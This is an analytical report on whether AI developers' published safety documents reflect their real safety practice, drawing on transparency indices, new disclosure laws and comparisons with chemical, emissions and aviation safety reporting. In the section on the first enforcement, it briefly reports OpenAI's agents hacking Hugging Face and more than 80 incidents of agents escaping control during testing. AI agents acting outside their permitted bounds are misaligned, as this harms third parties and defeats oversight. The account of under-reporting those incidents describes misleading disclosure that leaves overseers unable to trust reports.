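Z.ai has no published safety framework and got a D for Information Sharing, but it answered the survey, which may have helped reveal its safety practice. The institute credits it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing threats from internal use, which someone looking only for a safety framework would have missed. The panel still gave Z.ai an F for both Risk Assessment and Governance.

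Security and competition, the usual excuses for silence, don't explain well why xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't respond to the survey. Sixteen of its questions concern whistleblowing policies, and a company can explain how employees report problems without helping hackers or rivals. The four companies may have had ordinary reasons for not responding, such as a small policy team or a legal department that distrusts questionnaires from campaigners.

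Survey answers have the same weakness as system cards, because the company writes both. They can reveal a practice that nobody had asked about before, but they can't prove that it works or that staff follow it.

### How much the evidence for quiet care is worth

Most of the evidence that developers with thin safety reports are careful comes from the developers themselves, so its value depends on how easily a careless developer could have produced the same evidence. Suppose that half of these developers are careful and that, when asked, all of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones say they tested their models before release. Such a statement should then raise a reader's estimate that a developer is careful from 50% to only about 53%.

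Costlier evidence is stronger. Suppose instead that 30% of careful developers and 5% of careless ones would pay for an outside assessment that they couldn't veto. Learning that a company had done so should raise the estimated probability that it is careful to about 86%. The percentages are invented, but the two kinds of evidence do differ in strength.

By this standard, Google's April 2025 statement was very weak evidence. Its later technical report was considerably stronger because it gave specific scores, including one that had triggered an internal alarm. The anonymous account of DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation is weak, and the Concordia assessment is much stronger, though only for the version it covers. OpenAI also gave something up by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the reason.

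These cases make it plausible that some developers are more careful than their reports suggest, but none proves that a company tested a model thoroughly before release and kept the results private. Such a company would be very hard to identify, because the evidence needed to identify it would also make its results public. Nobody can say whether such companies are rare or just undetected.

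## What changed when disclosure was scored or required

Whether a company becomes more careful as its reports become more complete is easier to judge from what companies did after researchers began scoring their disclosure in 2023, and after governments began requiring it. Comparing developers at a single point in time can't show this.

### The rise in 2024

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. For the first edition, the researchers searched public sources for information on ten developers. For the second, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to report on each one themselves. Fourteen agreed, and each disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this information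 was too vague to earn a point, but the rest added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise from 37 to 58.

Most of the new facts seem to describe what companies were already doing. The researchers scored AI21 Labs on the same language model, Jurassic-2, in both rounds, and its score rose from 25 to 75. The company published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the second round. It had trained the model before the first, so the extra 50 points are evidence of better reporting, not more careful training. OpenAI, scored on GPT-4 both times, gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

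Part of the rise came from changes in which companies took part. The score for data labour, which covers how companies treat the people who write and label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more of the companies in the second edition used no outside workers. Among companies that did use them, the score was 36%. Bommasani and colleagues also found very little progress on measuring whether a model's safeguards work. Such measurements would have been better evidence of safety practice than most of what companies disclosed.

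Public scoring can change conduct, though. Bommasani and colleagues cite an audit of face recognition systems that compared accuracy across demographic groups. The first round, in 2017, found large gaps in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. A second round a year later found that those three companies had narrowed their gaps considerably. It also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first round hadn't covered, and found gaps about as large as the original three had shown in 2017. This is persuasive evidence that scoring made a difference, because a general improvement in the technology should have helped Amazon and Kairos too.

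A similar comparison for the FMTI gives a much weaker result. In 2024, the eight developers that the researchers had scored before averaged only about one point more than the six newcomers. If embarrassment over the 2023 scores had driven the improvement, the gap should have been wider. Scores more likely rose because the researchers now asked companies for information instead of searching for it. The comparison is imperfect, since four of the six newcomers released their models' weights and such developers tend to score higher. The two assessments also differ because a company can improve its FMTI score by writing documentation, whereas the face recognition audit measured how well products worked, so a company had to change its product to improve its result.

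### The fall in 2025

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index can't be compared directly with earlier editions because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only 9 unchanged. Stanford HAI's summary of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), mentions the change of criteria in the text but not in the headline.

The companies also changed, which accounts for most of the fall. The averages in the last two rows below were calculated for this report from the published scores.

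| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

The four companies new to the 2025 edition (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22, which lowered the overall average. Among the seven companies that reported for themselves in both years, the average hardly moved, even though many of the questions had become harder. Individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other five all lost points, with Meta falling by 29. It is therefore fair to say that transparency declined at Meta and OpenAI, but not across the industry.

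Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, which a change of indicators can't explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Its GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse and how the company warns, suspends or bans users, but the o3 card contained little on the subject. OpenAI may have been enforcing its rules just as strictly when it released o3, but outsiders can tell only that it wrote less about enforcement.

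Mistral's score on the index fell from 55 to 18, partly because its conduct changed. It released the weights of its flagship model in 2024 but not those of its 2025 flagship. Withholding the weights lowered Mistral's transparency score, though it also made the model's safeguards harder to remove. The rest of the fall is harder to interpret because Mistral also stopped writing its own report for the index.

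### Fewer companies took part

In 2024, the FMTI researchers approached 19 developers, and 14 (74%) submitted reports. In 2025, they approached 23, and 7 (30%) submitted reports, all of which had taken part before. Some of the drop comes from approaching a wider group of companies, but Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft reported in 2024 and didn't in 2025. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business selling to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

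Low participation is evidence that a high FMTI score isn't worth much to most developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. IBM may have more to gain, because it advertises trustworthiness to business customers who are accountable for the models they use.

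By contrast, participation in the AI Safety Index has risen. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that companies had shown little or no interest in the institute's survey at first, but five of the nine answered the latest one. He also said the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, though he has an obvious interest in believing this and gave no example of a decision that had changed. The survey is also a much smaller task than the FMTI, with 35 questions instead of 100 indicators.

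### Making empty answers harder

The FMTI researchers had noticed that companies could earn points for useless disclosures. Under the old rules, a developer earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, and a capability could be as broad as "text generation". The new rule requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically trained for in the later stages of building the model. Seven of the 13 companies met it. The average score for the capabilities section fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. The section's other questions also changed, but companies had clearly earned part of the old score with statements that almost any developer could make about almost any model.

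Wan and colleagues tightened the rule on reproducible tests in the same way. A company must now publish its code and prompts to earn the point, instead of meeting a vaguer standard. This makes the 2025 index harder to satisfy with general statements. However, they made some other points easier to earn, for example by asking only about a company's five largest data sources.

The researchers also gave companies a sample answer for each indicator for the first time. IBM, which scored 95, formatted almost all of its answers to match the samples. Answers tailored to the scorers can still be informative. For the indicator on risk tests, for instance, IBM listed its model's scores for seven kinds of harm, such as deception and violence, instead of referring readers to a technical report. Sample answers make good disclosures easier to write, but they also make those disclosures weaker evidence of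 how much a company had thought about the subject beforehand.

Longer answers weren't always more informative. Companies that once left an indicator blank now often explain why they won't answer. Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary, which made the document longer but told readers almost nothing. Google declined to disclose information for 30, in some cases giving specific reasons, such as the risk that details of its training data would help someone poison that data. A specific reason is useful because outsiders can argue with it.

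### Whether effort should count

After companies received their provisional scores in 2025, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. Their scores rose by 9.71 points on average, and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled from public sources. Both findings support Wan and colleagues' view that the scores partly reflect effort.

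More open companies may also be more willing to write reports. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as whether a company publishes its terms of use or releases its code. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group does seem more open, but its lead on these indicators is much smaller than its lead overall, so a good part of the twofold difference probably comes from who wrote the report.

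The score partly reflects how much effort a developer puts into reporting, so it is a less reliable measure of how careful the developer is. A company with spare policy staff can gain ten points in two months without changing anything about its models. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2025 even though they wrote their own reports and it did not, so its true lead in openness may be larger than the gap in scores.

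The opposing view is that disclosure is useful whatever the company's motive, because the public ends up knowing more. Bommasani and colleagues argue that an index also gives companies concrete targets and gives more influence to employees who want openness. Some companies set up internal processes for the 2024 edition, so the scoring changed at least how they collect and approve information. An employee who has to answer 100 questions about a model must find out who in the company knows the answers, and may learn that nobody does. These are reasons to run the index, but they don't show that its scores measure safety. There is no published example of a developer fixing a safeguard because of an FMTI question.

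### What the laws make developers publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government the power to check. The government checks are less developed than the company disclosures, since they conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

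New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has passed a comparable law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the code covers model documentation and copyright. For the most advanced models, it also covers risk assessment, safeguards, security and the reporting of serious incidents. Much of this information goes to regulators. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little public disclosure beyond a summary of training data, and that the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing more.

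Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code also involve regular private reports to the authorities. A developer could therefore write far more about safety without its public documents getting any longer.

Companies that signed the EU code (including xAI, which signed only part of it) scored 11.2 points higher on the 2025 FMTI than those that didn't. This gap is weak evidence of the code's effect, because the EU published the code when the researchers were already partway through scoring, and more open companies were probably more willing to sign. The code does seem to have influenced what some documents cover. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers should assess, and Google added that risk to its safety framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also includes it.

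### Fuller frameworks, weaker pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute found in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Google DeepMind, for example, added sections on misalignment and on models used inside the company. But the institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who has the power to decide.

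Over a similar period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some made the pledge depend on what their competitors did. The index's reviewers called this moving the goalposts and judged that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios also reported the change, but it relied on the institute's findings, so its story isn't separate confirmation. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This might lead them to judge a revision harshly, but they are unlikely to have invented revisions to the published policies of four companies.

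In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, making it more informative but less binding. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 replaced this with a weaker commitment that takes account of what other developers are doing. It also introduced regular risk reports, which have since revealed several of Anthropic's own failures. The revision would therefore count as an improvement if the policy were measured by how much information it produces. The Future of Life Institute focused on the pledge and recommended that Anthropic reverse the "walk-back".

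Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to study the most capable models. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building, and it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic had rivals too. By 2026 the models were much closer to the danger levels, so the pledge had become much more likely to require a pause.

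Removing a promise to pause makes a framework more accurate if the company was never going to pause alone, but a conditional promise is harder to check. Outsiders could have noticed if Anthropic had passed a stated danger level without adequate safeguards and kept going. They can't easily tell whether its view of its competitors justified continuing, because that depends on private judgements about other companies' private work.

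A weaker pledge also doesn't prove that a company has become less willing to hold back. OpenAI was one of the four companies the institute criticised in July, but in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests. That decision doesn't show that OpenAI would have kept the old promise, because a company gives up much less by withholding one finished model than by halting development while rivals continue.

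### The first enforcement

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would affect risk management or actual harm. No published study since then seems to have compared developers' testing or safeguards before and after SB 53.

SB 53, California's AI safety law, played little part in the first serious test of a developer's conduct. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. California's suit over the attack relies on older laws, and complaints that OpenAI broke SB 53 have so far led to no public ruling.

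The lawsuit nevertheless produced an unusual figure for how much a developer leaves out of its public disclosures. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them. OpenAI may have counted incidents more broadly for the investigators than for its public list. It had also earlier defended not announcing one incident by saying that it resembled others it had already shared.

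Even the figure of 80 may be incomplete, because the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full number of incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a state with the power to demand documents still had trouble getting a complete account, so voluntary reports are unlikely to provide one.

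The suit could also affect what developers write, because the state is suing partly over OpenAI's assurances that its tests were under strict control. A company lawyer might respond by asking engineers to improve the controls or, more quickly, by removing the assurances from the next system card.

### Goodhart's law, revision or competition

The FMTI seems to have been too weak an incentive to distort disclosure much, except perhaps at a company like IBM that can market its transparency to customers. Some of the points from 2024, including those for vague statements about capabilities, fit Goodhart's law, which would predict that companies raise their scores with statements that are easy to make. But many of the newly disclosed facts were specific and useful, and in 2025 most developers declined to report or let their scores fall.

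Legal requirements are a stronger incentive, and the frameworks written under them fit Goodhart's law better. Developers added the sections regulators were looking for but often stayed vague about the thresholds and lines of authority that would constrain them. In the clearest example of a document growing without a matching change in what the company published, OpenAI promised risk tiers and then left them out of three system cards in a row.

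The weaker pledges to pause probably have more to do with competition than with SB 53, which gives companies a reason to promise less by obliging them to keep the promises in their frameworks. If the law were the main cause, they should have cut back on promises of every kind. Instead they added commitments to assess more risks and, in Anthropic's case, to publish regular reports and undergo third-party audits, and they weakened the one promise that could have put them behind their rivals. Ordinary revision is a less convincing explanation, since four companies all relaxed this commitment as their models grew more capable. Fear of legal liability may still have contributed, because a promise to halt development is also the most expensive one to be caught breaking.

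## What larger studies in other industries found

Comparisons of AI developers cover only about a dozen companies, and most of what outsiders know about their practice comes from the companies' own documents. Researchers who study industrial pollution, by contrast, can compare what hundreds of companies write about the environment with what their plants emit, because larger US factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987.

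### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and during the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Members of the main trade association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices.

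Like an AI developer's safety framework, the codes let each company set its own targets. Using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company also graded its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check these assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members polluted less than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal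 for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch. This second result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox are more confident that membership didn't speed up improvement.

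Total emissions followed a similar pattern. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members and by only about 2 at members. This may be because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

A customer who assumed that members were cleaner than other companies would therefore have been wrong on average. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had the most to gain from joining, since a shared code made it harder for outsiders to tell them from clean ones. But the detection effect may also have made members look dirtier, if they measured their emissions more carefully.

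King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body that one earlier study credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. The chemical industry was moving in that direction by 2002, when it told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

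### Do polluters write more or less?

Membership of a programme is a crude measure of documentation. Other researchers read what companies had written, and two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Patten, 2002) found that companies with worse toxic-release records disclosed more. *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) found that cleaner companies disclosed more.

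| | Patten | Clarkson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 131 US firms, in both high- and low-polluting industries | 191 US firms, all in the five most polluting industries |
| Documents | Annual reports for 1990 | Environmental and social reports, and websites |
| What counted as disclosure | Discussion of topics such as environmental policy, pollution controls and compliance with the law | Voluntary disclosures only, scored on an index based on the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines for sustainability reports |
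| Result | Worse performers disclosed more | Better performers disclosed more |

A company can score higher on a topic-based measure because it has problems. A company that keeps breaking pollution rules has more to write about compliance, and the law may require it to disclose some of this. Clarkson and colleagues tried to avoid this effect by counting only voluntary disclosures.

Different measures can rank companies in opposite orders based on the same reports. Suppose a heavy polluter's report contains six general statements about its concern for the environment and no figures, while a cleaner rival's contains one such statement and three emissions figures. Counting every item puts the polluter ahead, six to four, but counting only figures puts the rival ahead, three to none. Clarkson and colleagues themselves found patterns in their data that legitimacy theory explains better than the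 disclosure models do. According to Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, which describes their work, companies shamed into disclosure by bad press tend to release more "soft" information that is hard to verify.

Different measures can't fully explain the conflicting results, though. Researchers who applied the Clarkson team's method to 324 US electric utilities also found that cleaner companies disclosed more, but another study used the team's framework on 74 US firms and found the opposite. A later study of 51 Australian firms, co-written by Clarkson, found that the worse performers disclosed more.

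*Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 16 such studies, covering 2,672 companies. The average correlation between disclosure and performance was 0.01, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.11. By comparison, the interval for the eight AI developers in both the FMTI and the Safety Index was 0.2 to 0.96. Cho and colleagues got the same result when they added estimates for seven studies that hadn't published enough data. The average also stayed near zero as they added newer studies, despite stricter regulation and better reporting guidelines.

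Although the average was near zero, the results varied between studies, and chance would not explain about 82% of that variation. Disclosure may well be a good sign in some settings and a bad one in others. Cho and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the variation, and only the decade the data came from made a significant difference. The measures used, the country and the type of industry did not explain much of it. With only 16 studies, however, they could easily have missed a real effect of how researchers measured disclosure.

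A correlation can also be zero when two things are closely related. Suppose five companies, ordered from dirtiest to cleanest, publish environmental reports of 50, 20, 10, 20 and 50 pages. The correlation between cleanliness and length is zero, yet the two longest reports come from the dirtiest and cleanest companies. Two of the studies that Cho and colleagues reviewed, one of 363 US firms and one of 533 Chinese firms, found this U-shape. The long reports from clean firms would fit the disclosure models, and those from dirty firms would fit legitimacy theory. If AI developers behave the same way, an unusually full report is a reason to examine the developer more closely, but it doesn't indicate whether the developer's safety practice is good or bad.

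### Disclosing the less harmful part

Companies can also mislead by choosing which true figures to publish. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a 2016 study by Marquis, Toffel and Yanhua Zhou, measured this for 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. For each company, the study took the share of relevant environmental impacts for which the company published figures, and subtracted the share of its total environmental damage that those impacts caused.

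Their example is a railway company that discloses 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%. If those 22 cause only 51% of the damage, the company scores 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means the company looks more open than it is. A company that published only its most damaging impact would have a negative score.

More damaging companies were less selective, by nearly half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of extra damage. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to scrutiny, because a notorious polluter that hides its main pollutant is likely to get caught. The pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in those with better protection of civil liberties, which supports their explanation. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange were also less selective, averaging −0.11 compared with −0.05 for the others. Both averages are below zero, so the typical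 company wasn't hiding its worst impacts behind trivial ones.

Marquis and Toffel counted only published figures, so a company could have disclosed its main pollutant and added vague assurances without affecting its score. Their result may therefore be compatible with the finding that companies under pressure give out soft information, although the two seem to conflict.

The study's measure of damage is also a poor indicator of how careful a company is. It comes from a model that estimates pollution from a company's revenue in each of 464 industries, so a well-run steelmaker would still count as highly damaging. The study therefore provides evidence that scrutiny makes disclosure more representative, but little evidence about whether representative reports come from well-run companies.

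Someone could calculate the same score for AI developers if there were an agreed way to weight the risks. The environmental weights came from research on the cost of each pollutant to society. For AI, the nearest substitute is expert opinion, such as the ratings Saeri and colleagues used from a panel of 272 specialists. Even a rough score would distinguish a system card that covers ten minor risks from one that covers the two most serious.

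### What happened when the UK required reporting

None of these studies shows how a company's conduct changes when it has to disclose more. The best evidence on that comes from a UK rule that took effect in October 2013. The rule required listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but did not require them to cut emissions.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 UK companies with about 100 listed companies in other EU countries that the rule didn't cover. Emissions were changing across Europe for many reasons, so comparing the UK companies' emissions before and after the rule would have been misleading on its own. Suppose emissions fell from 100 to 90 at the other companies and from 100 to 83 at the UK companies. If the UK companies would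 otherwise have followed the same path, they would have reached 90 without the rule, and its effect would be the further fall from 90 to 83, or about 8%.

The study found roughly the same, with main estimates between 7% and 9%. The UK companies' emissions also fell by about 10% relative to their sales, so the companies hadn't simply shrunk. Their profit margins didn't change significantly.

The study is persuasive because its emissions data came from the European carbon market, where accredited outsiders verify each site's emissions. Emissions were also measured the same way before and after 2013, so a company couldn't produce the result by writing a better report. Downar and colleagues left out power stations because the UK introduced an extra carbon charge on electricity producers in 2013.

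More surprisingly, the figures were already public. Anyone could look up a site's emissions in the European register, but to get a company's total they had to work out which sites it owned and add them up. More than two-thirds of the UK companies also voluntarily gave information to a global disclosure project. The new rule put one total per company in a document that investors read, and directors who were reckless about complying faced fines. Downar and colleagues describe the effect as a "pillory". They cite a similar American case, in which mines became safer after mining companies had to include safety citations in their annual reports, even though the citations were already public.

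The 8% estimate is less certain than it looks. Only 24 companies were subject to the rule, all in one country, so anything else that affected large UK companies after 2013 could have contributed, including other environmental reporting introduced by the same law. Downar and colleagues estimated a cut of 14–18% in a 2020 draft, so the result depends considerably on the analysis. Some of the emissions may have only moved to other companies, since a company can lower its direct emissions by closing its own generator and buying electricity. The data also didn't cover sites outside Europe. Still, three other studies of emissions reporting rules, two of them on the same UK rule, reached broadly similar conclusions.

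### The Nimrod safety case

Many safety documents concern accidents that may never happen, unlike emissions, which happen every day. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that is supposed to identify every serious hazard and show that it is under control.

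*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up between 2001 and 2005. BAE gave the impression that it had finished its part of the work when it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

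The document may have done more harm than having none, because it replaced the search that could have found the fault. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading the reports. Outside checking, which King and Lenox found missing from Responsible Care, therefore helps only if the checkers do the work. This one example can't show how many other safety cases were as bad.

### What carries over to AI developers

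The laws that now require AI developers to publish safety frameworks are more like Responsible Care than the UK emissions rule. They leave the details to each company and don't produce a single verified number that outsiders can compare from year to year. California's law is binding, unlike Responsible Care, but regulators can enforce it only if they can tell what the developer did.

Downar and colleagues call greenhouse gases a relative exception among environmental and social topics because companies and regulators agree on how to measure them. Most AI safety practice has no agreed measure. Incident counts are a poor substitute because of the detection effect, and attack tests cover only the safeguards that an outsider can reach.

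The effect of a safety programme on rare catastrophes is even harder to measure. King and Lenox studied routine emissions and left out accidents, which are too infrequent to reveal much about a company's performance, so they couldn't test whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely. For the same reason, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that an AI developer is safe, just as 30 years of flying didn't show that the Nimrod was safe.

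Researchers would also struggle to repeat the UK comparison for AI developers. It depended on around 100 similar companies that the rule didn't cover, whereas the American and European rules together cover most of the leading AI developers.

Some parts of AI safety practice could be measured the way emissions are. A developer could report what share of all conversations with its models passed through its bioweapon classifiers, and an accredited outside auditor could check the figure against the logs. The figure would be reliable only if it also counted conversations in places such as the contractor platforms that Anthropic had overlooked.
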